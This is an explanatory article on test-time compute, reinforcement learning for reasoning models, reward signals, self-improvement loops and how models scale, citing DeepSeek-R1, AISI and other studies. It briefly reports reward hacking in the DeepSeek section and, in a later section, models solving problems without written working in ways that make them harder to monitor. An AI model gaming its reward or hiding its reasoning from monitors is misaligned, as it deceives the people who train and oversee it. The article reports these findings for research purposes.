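# Test-time compute, reinforcement learning and self-improving models: how far can training go without concrete rewards?

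## What are test-time compute, reinforcement learning on reasoning, and a concrete reward?

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its responses and making it more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. Since 2024, developers have combined the two by using reinforcement learning to train models to write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. The resulting models solve much harder problems. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models this way.

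In the early successes, the score came from checking whether the final number matched an answer key or whether a program passed its tests. A score like this, from a check that leaves little to dispute, is a concrete reward. Most of what people ask a model has no answer key or test, so researchers have tried weaker signals, some of which the model computes from its own output. They don't yet know how far training can go on these signals.

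### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To write a response, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick is partly random, so the same model can respond differently to the same question. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Using the trained model is called inference, or test time, and the weights normally stay fixed during this stage.

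A model can spend more computation on a question by writing more tokens before it answers. This reasoning text is called its chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" immediately, then stretched each clue to fit. A reasoning model went through the clues first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. A longer chain of thought doesn't guarantee a better answer, since the text can also be irrelevant or repetitive.

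Another way is to sample several responses to the same question and choose among them. How much this helps depends heavily on the method of choosing.

### One problem, many samples

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses a word problem about a restaurant bill. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses and tips 20% of the total, so they spend $108. One of the model's responses left out the appetizer and got $96.

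Suppose a model answers $96 (answer A) in 40% of its responses, $108 (answer B) in 35%, and various other totals in the remaining 25%. The correct answer is B.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single problem, it is the chance that at least one is correct. Here pass@1 is 35%. The chance that ten responses all fail is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, so pass@10 is about 98.7%. When pass@1 is estimated from a finite batch of responses, using that estimate in this formula consistently underestimates pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) avoids this by calculating the chance that at least one of k responses drawn from the batch without replacement is correct.

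A pass@10 of 98.7% is useful only if someone can tell which of the ten responses is right. Majority voting doesn't require this, because it picks the most common final answer among the samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports that voting over sampled chains of thought improved arithmetic in all four models tested. The usual explanation, given in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that many lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while wrong ones lead to different answers.

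In the restaurant problem, the errors cluster on $96 because forgetting the appetizer is a natural slip and always produces that answer. With more samples, the vote shares approach 40% and 35%, and the vote settles on A. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in general, when some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right one falls to zero as the number of samples grows. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting, which needs the right answer to be the single most probable one, with pass@k, where any chance of a right answer helps if something can pick out the best response.

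Extra sampling therefore lowers accuracy here. A single response is right 35% of the time, but B finishes ahead of A in only about 26% of attempts with 100 votes and about 3% with 1,000. By a rule in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), identifying the leading answer with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 samples when the lead is this narrow. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can fail. A vote with too few samples may miss the model's most probable answer, which can be fixed by taking more samples. More samples don't help when the most probable answer is itself wrong, as on the restaurant problem, where B wins only through sampling noise.

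Such cases are realistic because correct answers are not always the most frequent, especially on complex tasks, according to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Huang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fewer responses tended to support the winning answer when it was wrong. A winning share of 40% would then be a warning. But a model can also give the same wrong answer almost every time, and Wang and colleagues point out that this looks just like reliability.

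### Reinforcement learning and the reward

Sampling and voting leave the weights as they were. To make the model give B more often, its developers have to train it.

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it may give. For each training question, the software samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts. A verifier assigns each rollout a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward rollouts more probable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each rollout relative to the rest of its group. Some researchers reserve the word "verifier" for checks that cannot pass a wrong answer, but it is commonly used more broadly for any procedure, program or model that judges whether a response is right.

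With an answer key, the reward can be simple. If y is a rollout, ans(y) is the final answer a program extracts from it, and a is the answer in the key, then the reward is 1 when ans(y) = a and 0 otherwise. Rollouts ending in $108 get 1 and all others get 0, however common $96 is. Training on rewards that a program can compute is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with concrete rewards. The company sampled 16 responses per question. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format so that a program could compare it with the answer key. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, went to responses that kept their reasoning inside a marked block, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. On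 the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, the model's accuracy with one answer per problem (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers to each problem, raised the score to 86.7%.

An alternative to a program is a learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict how good a response is. DeepSeek-AI did not use these models for reasoning training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. It used them in the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, to train helpfulness and safety, which have no answer key. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because it had found that longer training on them could lead to hacking.

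A concrete reward is explicit and repeatable, but it can be incomplete. A rollout that reaches $108 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward of 1 as a rollout with sound reasoning. In their July 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu note that selecting solutions by their final answer lets in lucky guesses with wrong reasoning, and that a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect.

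### The self-improvement loop

In a self-improvement loop, a model is trained repeatedly on its own responses. Each round consists of generating responses, evaluating them, selecting some and updating the weights, and the updated model then generates the responses for the next round. An early version is *STaR*, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The researchers started with a large set of questions and answers and about ten examples of worked reasoning. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for every question. A program discarded the responses with wrong answers, the researchers trained the original model on the rest, and the newly trained model wrote the next batch.

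On the restaurant problem, this filter would keep the 35% of responses that end in $108. If the model never solves a problem, the filter keeps none of its responses, and the loop stalls once a round solves no new problems. To address this, the researchers showed the model the right answer, had it write reasoning that leads there, and trained it on that reasoning as though it had been given no hint. After 16 rounds of practice at adding numbers of up to five digits, the model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning.

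STaR depends on an answer key, but the term "self-improvement" doesn't rule out outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the loop run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on earlier ones, but it allows outside verifiers, teacher models and reward models. Readers therefore have to look at the evaluation step to learn whether anything outside a "self-improving" model checks its work.

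A model can also get better without getting better at improving itself. STaR's reasoning and the training data it wrote improved from round to round, but the researchers' filter and training procedure stayed the same. A model that got better at improving itself would change the procedure too, for example by devising a better filter or a better way to update its weights, so that later rounds achieved more than they would have under the old procedure. Chen and colleagues call the narrower case, in which a model improves against a fixed outside evaluator, "bounded self-refinement". They reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also modify the criteria or methods of improvement, and they find that nearly all published work is bounded.

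Some systems fall between these, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent discussed in the survey that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the versions it has produced. It can edit part of its own machinery, but a fixed set of coding benchmarks determines which edits count as progress. The survey also describes the opposite problem, which it calls "scientific amnesia". Developers put a model through one training campaign after another and its behaviour improves, but no knowledge accumulates about how to run the next campaign better.

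### Reward signals from most to least concrete

Every kind of loop needs a signal that distinguishes good responses from bad. The most concrete signal comes from a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Polu and Sutskever's theorem prover GPT-f (2020) is an early example of a language model used with a proof checker. The next most concrete signal is whether the final answer matches a known correct answer, as in STaR.

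A softer way to use the answer key is to measure how probable the model's reasoning makes the reference answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduced TRICE, which raises the probability of the correct answer averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. In the restaurant problem, that average is the 35% from earlier. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) uses no questions or answers. It trains a model to write short thoughts in the middle of ordinary web text and rewards a thought when it makes the words that follow more probable than the model's other thoughts do.

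A judge is a model that grades responses, and a rubric is a written list of criteria the judge applies. The reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, is a judge trained on people's preferences. In the later paper Self-Rewarding Language Models, the same model writes and judges the responses.

Huang and colleagues trained their model using only questions, by keeping the responses that agreed with its own majority vote. *TTRL* (2025) turned the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning, giving 1 to each rollout that matches the majority and 0 to the rest. The majority answer serves as a pseudo-label, one of the model's own answers that training treats as correct. Despite its name, "test-time reinforcement learning", the method does update the model's weights, using test questions without answers. Confidence methods, which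 Wang and colleagues trace to 2025, measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are, without comparing the result with anything else.

| Reward signal | What it would reward in the restaurant problem | What must come from outside the model | Early method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof or executed test | A program for computing bills that returns the right totals on test cases | A proof checker and a formal statement, or software to run code and a set of tests | GPT-f (2020) |
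| Matched final answer | $108 only | An answer key and a program to compare answers | STaR (2022), by Zelikman and colleagues |
| Likelihood of a reference answer or of real text | Reasoning that makes "$108" more probable | Reference answers, or text that people wrote | TRICE (2023), by Phan and colleagues |
| Rubric or judge | Whatever the judge approves, such as counting the appetizer | Written criteria, human preferences or a separate judge model | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) |
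| Majority vote | $96, given enough samples | Questions | *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), by Huang and colleagues |
| Confidence | Whichever total the model produces with most certainty | Questions | Entropy and self-certainty rewards (2025) |

Chen and colleagues rank signals by reliability in much the same order. Researchers did not start using them in that order, and were already training on majority votes in 2022, the year of STaR. The more important difference is that every signal above majority vote in the table can bring in some information about the bill that the model did not supply, although most of that is lost when a model judges itself. With votes and confidence, nothing outside the model can reveal that the appetizer is missing, and reinforcement learning on the vote would usually train the model towards $96.

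### How much research there is

Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers on self-improving AI from 2024 to 2026. The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement during use, such as revising drafts or updating weights. Another 340 cover training loops, in which a model updates its weights using its own data or rewards. Self-evaluation accounts for 318 papers, which study the judges, verifiers, reward models and rubrics used to decide what counts as better. Of these 318, 82% appeared in 2026. The remaining papers cover systems that carry out AI research (139) and theory, limits and safety (60).

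These counts show where researchers have put their attention, not which methods succeed. They come from a sample, and the search method favoured recent and busy topics. The surveyors estimate that about 54 of the 379 papers they added in a second round of searching are only loosely related to the subject. The median paper was a few months old when they wrote, too recent for citations to be a useful measure of its worth.

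## How much does extra computation at test time improve reasoning?

How much extra computation at test time helps depends on the task and on whether something outside the model can check its answers. The broadest recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Compute budgets far above the usual level raised scores by about 12 percentage points on two sets of very hard questions and by almost nothing on a set of medical questions.

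### Ways to spend the computation

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups methods of using extra computation at test time by where that computation goes. The simplest method puts all of it into one response. Software can block the token that would end the response, or insert a request to check the work, and the model then keeps reasoning or revises its answer. But if the model misread the question at the start, it has to catch the mistake without another attempt to compare against.

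Parallel sampling produces several complete responses, and then a vote, a program or a judge picks one. If a learned judge scores N responses and the software returns the top scorer, the method is called best-of-N. Tree search evaluates responses before they are finished. The model proposes several next steps, and the software scores the partial solutions, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. This saves the compute needed to finish unpromising attempts, but it may drop one that would have led to the right answer.

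Long agent runs combine these methods and add tools. The model repeatedly runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for millions of tokens. That is more text than a model can take in at once, so software replaces the older text with a summary the model writes. Tools also bring in evidence from outside the model, such as an error message or a failed test.

### The first curves

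OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 in September 2024. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1's performance rose consistently with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. It plotted accuracy on AIME problems against compute on a logarithmic scale. Each step along such a scale multiplies the compute, so a steady climb means that each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much compute as the one before.

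A month earlier, Snell and colleagues had argued that scaling test-time compute in the best way "can be more effective than scaling model parameters", or weights. Hariri and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that adjusting compute to each question's difficulty can work better than taking the same number of samples every time. Cost also matters, because a developer pays for training once but for test-time compute on every question.

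"s1: Simple test-time scaling" (2025) controlled the length of reasoning in s1, a model with 32 billion weights, by blocking the token that ends the reasoning. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose as the average chain of thought grew from about 500 tokens to several thousand.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (AISI's McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger budgets, from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. It includes 12 models and seven benchmarks, though none of the benchmarks covers all 12 models.

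The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task ten times. In each run it could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. In five of the runs it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. After every unsuccessful or unjudged submission, the model was prompted to refine its answer or try something quite different. A separate model stopped runs that had started repeating the same answer. The token budgets count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, so a budget of 10 million tokens allows far less than 10 million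 tokens of reasoning.

The researchers compared scores on each benchmark at its usual token budget and at the new limit. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the table's last column gives each gain as a rough rate per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain and spread (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
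|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
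| HealthBench | 100 hard medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the budget there grew by less than half. The rate of improvement was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. On HealthBench, the models had over 600 times the usual budget and gained almost nothing. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget raised scores by 0.3 points.

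The two large gains have spreads nearly as large as the gains, so the average doesn't reliably predict any one model's gain. The FrontierMath figure also rests on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems. The problems are public, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. Still, the differences between models follow a pattern, with the two oldest, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelling off early on FrontierMath while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

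Results on the two cybersecurity benchmarks came from earlier AISI runs, all with feedback. One benchmark consists of 71 exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

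Newer models benefited more from a large budget mainly because they could solve more tasks. On every benchmark in this part of the analysis, which excluded The Last Ones, they solved a larger share of tasks in at least two runs. They also solved tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. A test at one small budget can therefore miss much of the difference between older and newer models.

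### Finding the right answer and knowing it

Submitting more than once raised scores on all five main benchmarks, and feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores there rose by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it, measured from the first submission to the highest level. These gains differ from the one in the table because they start from a model's first answer, however much of the budget the model had used by then.

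The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions, so models couldn't work through the options. Telling a model that its answer is wrong still helps a great deal. For example, a model that keeps answering $96 to the restaurant problem could move on to $108. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising for 12 or 13 submissions, many of them short attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback raised the gain from 12.7 to 16.0 points. The other three benchmarks also showed somewhat larger gains with feedback, but statistical tests found no significant effect on success.

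All these figures use cumulative scoring, which credits a run if any of its submissions was correct or, on HealthBench, scores the run by its best submission. This is close to pass@k within a single run. If a model without feedback submits the right answer on its third try but replaces it with a wrong one on its fifth, the run still gets full credit, even though a user who took the final answer would get the wrong one.

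To check how much this matters, McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs, counting only the first or last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept correct answers once they had them. The models could therefore have gained the full 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam unaided only if they had always recognised their own right answers. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

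The 25.2 points depend on an answer key, and anyone who has the key doesn't need the model's answer. Such feedback is more realistic for code and formal proofs, where a program can check a solution that nobody knew beforehand. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they used one simple setup for every task, without tree search or other elaborate methods. But cumulative scoring inflates the results, so the study doesn't show how much a user would gain without a checker.

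### One long run or ten short ones

The researchers also used the recorded runs to compare one long attempt (pass@1) with ten attempts that share the same total budget (pass@10). Ten attempts raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where an above-median score counted as a success. The gain was under 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and it was about 6 points on TerminalBench.

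Splitting the token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt gets enough tokens to make progress. Ten attempts began to outperform one at roughly 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even though a single success among the ten would have counted.

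More attempts also give a grader more chances to pass a wrong answer. If it passes each wrong answer with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then the chance of at least one false pass among N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The language model GPT-4o-mini graded Humanity's Last Exam, so the researchers compared a sample of its verdicts with those of two stronger models. It had passed 1 of 2,186 wrong submissions. At that rate, ten attempts would inflate the score by at most half a point, far less than the 19-point gain.

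### Where more computation fails or hurts

A less accurate grader would change the result. If it passes 1% of wrong answers, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one out of a hundred. Hariri and colleagues describe a similar problem with best-of-N, which always returns the response with the highest score. A larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the judge overrates, so accuracy can rise with the first samples and then fall as more are added.

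Voting stops improving once it has settled on the model's most common answer, which on the restaurant problem is the wrong one.

A single chain of thought can also grow too long. McFadyen and colleagues cite Gema and colleagues' *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) as evidence that longer runs can lower performance, and some answers in their own HealthBench runs got worse with revision. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of mathematics and logic problems in which accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, or did not move steadily in one direction. These results suggest that there is a best length, with "underthinking" below it and "overthinking" above it.

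Laber and colleagues' own experiment, from September 2026, approached the limits from another side. They kept the token limit fixed and varied the size of the problem and of the model. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on four simple tasks: adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets match, deciding whether a string of n bits has an even number of ones, and finding a given item in a list of n. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as problems grew:

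p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate for a problem of size zero, p∞ is the floor for very large problems, and ν measures how large a problem the model can handle. When n reaches ν, the success rate has fallen about 63% of the way from p₀ to p∞. We would expect an exponential decline if each extra number carried the same small chance of a mistake. For addition, ν was about 26 in the smallest model and 364 in the largest, a 14-fold increase for 47 times as many weights.

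Correct answers also got longer as problems grew. In the list task, doubling the list made them 43% to 48% longer. Larger models did not write systematically shorter correct answers than smaller ones. This is compatible with AISI's finding that newer models often use fewer tokens, because Laber and colleagues compared sizes within one family, while newer models also differ in their training. The experiment doesn't show what a larger token budget would have done, but accuracy fell even though each response could run to 75,000 tokens, which should be ample for adding a few hundred numbers.

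### Runs that last for days

The longest runs have produced results that would hardly fit in a short answer. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and always have a value between 0 and 1. If the value has variance v across strings and the polynomial has degree d, then flipping some single bit should change the value, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. This implies that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a random string with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

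PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so. Lean gave the project a dependable way to tell a finished solution from a plausible one, which the models working on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback lacked.

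Anthropic ran a shorter project against HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find a better attack, which effectively halved the scheme's key strength, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. No system in everyday use was affected. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost at about $100,000 and describes the discovery as mostly autonomous.

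People still played a part in Anthropic's project. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed to the researchers' published prompts. In one, they complain that models assume a problem is impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". At least some of the prompts come from companion work on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

Each project is a single success, so it is hard to tell how much the long running time contributed and how much came from a stronger model or better software around it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, accepts the proof because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have understood it. But he does not know what role PSI's software played compared with the model.

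### Reasoning without writing

A stronger model may need less written reasoning. A language model carries out a limited series of calculations for each token it produces. Writing a chain of thought lets it repeat that series many times and build on the steps already written. Researchers can measure how well a model performs without a chain of thought by having it answer directly.

AISI's research for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) included such tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

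These gains are easy to confuse with gains from longer reasoning. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, each curve follows one model with fixed weights, so a rise along it comes from giving that model more tokens and more chances to submit. A gap between two models at the same budget is harder to interpret, because the newer model may use its written steps better or do more computation between them.

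OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought to the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. This ability improved as base models got better at predicting text, measured as lower perplexity, and some changes to the network's design also improved it. Two models can therefore differ in how well they reason before developers train either to reason at length.

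## How does reinforcement learning turn longer reasoning into a better model?

A language model usually answers better when it reasons at length or samples many responses than when it answers immediately. Reinforcement learning rewards the long attempts that succeed, so the model can later do in a single response what used to take many tries. This has worked well with concrete rewards, but researchers disagree about how much compute further gains will require.

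### From board games to written reasoning

The idea comes from programs that play board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applies a method called expert iteration to the game of Hex. A neural network can choose a move almost instantly, but a tree search chooses better moves by taking longer to look several moves ahead. In expert iteration, the network learns to imitate the moves the search chose. The improved network then guides the search towards promising moves, which makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

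DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same cycle to reach superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that its network learned to predict the moves its search chose and the results of its games against itself. The trained network guided the search so well that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

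AlphaZero produced all its own games, but the rules of the game determined who won. The rules were an outside verifier that took almost no compute to apply and never made a mistake. If the network overrated a position, it lost games from there, and training corrected the error.

STaR, the 2022 method from the first section, used sampled reasoning instead of the tree search and checked answers against an answer key instead of the rules. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) writes STaR's training step as minimising −log π(y, r | x), which makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning r and answer y that passed the check when it is given the question x.

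Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR only works if the starting model does better than chance. GPT-2, an early and much weaker model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a guess is right half the time, so the filter keeps a lot of bad reasoning. STaR also discards wrong responses, even though the model could learn from them what to avoid.

### How GRPO works

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, trains a model on both right and wrong responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less resource-intensive alternative to an algorithm called PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and its task is especially hard with long chains of thought because the model may later revise what it has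 written. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group instead, so it needs no critic.

For a question q, the current model writes G responses, o₁ to o_G, and the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each response then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model tries the restaurant problem eight times. Two rollouts reach the correct total of $108, four reach $96 and two reach other totals. With an answer key, the two correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, even though $96 is the most common answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

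Correct rollouts get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one rollout in 16 were right, its advantage would be about +3.87. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so GRPO cannot single out the step that went wrong. A rollout that is correct until it omits the appetizer gets −0.58 on every token, including those before the mistake.

The algorithm then changes the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

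J = (1/G) Σᵢ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_new ‖ π_ref)]

Here ρᵢ is the probability of response oᵢ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This ratio starts at 1. Raising ρᵢ increases J when the advantage is positive, and lowering it increases J when the advantage is negative. The clip limits how much one group of responses can change the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, once the probability of a correct response has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase J. The last term penalizes moving away from a reference model, with strength β.

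The ratio is necessary because the responses go out of date. In DeepSeek's training, the model wrote 8,192 responses at a time, which the software split into 16 batches with one update each. By the last batch, the responses came from a model 15 updates old. When training DeepSeek-R1, the company set ε to 10, a very loose limit, because smaller values stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while larger ones risked making training unstable.

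If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. When a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both right and wrong ones is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of 16, this chance is nearly 100% at p = 35%, but only about 15% at p = 1% or p = 99%. Training therefore works best on problems the model sometimes solves, and the model needs harder problems as it improves.

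### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this algorithm on a large scale to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as they report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had learned only to predict text. They skipped the usual step of training on worked examples because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. They rewarded the model only for correct answers and for using the required format.

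In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing about 5.3 million responses in all. Its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as its responses grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on allowing the model to write longer responses.

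The content of the reasoning changed as well. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on easy problems reached at least 90% early and stayed there.

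The company's original January 2025 preprint gave a lower final AIME score, 71.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The *Nature* version also gives details of cost, training data and safety. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The total for R1-Zero and R1 was $294,000. The base model cost roughly another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

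When reviewers asked about the data, DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but said the base model's training data included AI-written text from the web. To keep out test questions, they removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question, including about six million mathematical texts. Paraphrased questions could still have remained. The training data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, which is one reason researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or brings out existing ones.

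### A law for the returns to training

DeepSeek published one very successful run, which leaves open what another developer would get by spending twice as much. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on that question. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, held back 1,000 problems, and measured the average success rate on those every 100 steps. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

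R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the success rate after using compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60% reaches 45% at C_mid and 54% at twice that compute. At four times C_mid it reaches about 58%, so more compute can add at most two points.

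ScaleRL is a recipe that combines the best existing techniques. For a model with eight billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Developers can therefore compare recipes by fitting curves to partial runs, which is useful because some recipes that lead at first level off at lower performance.

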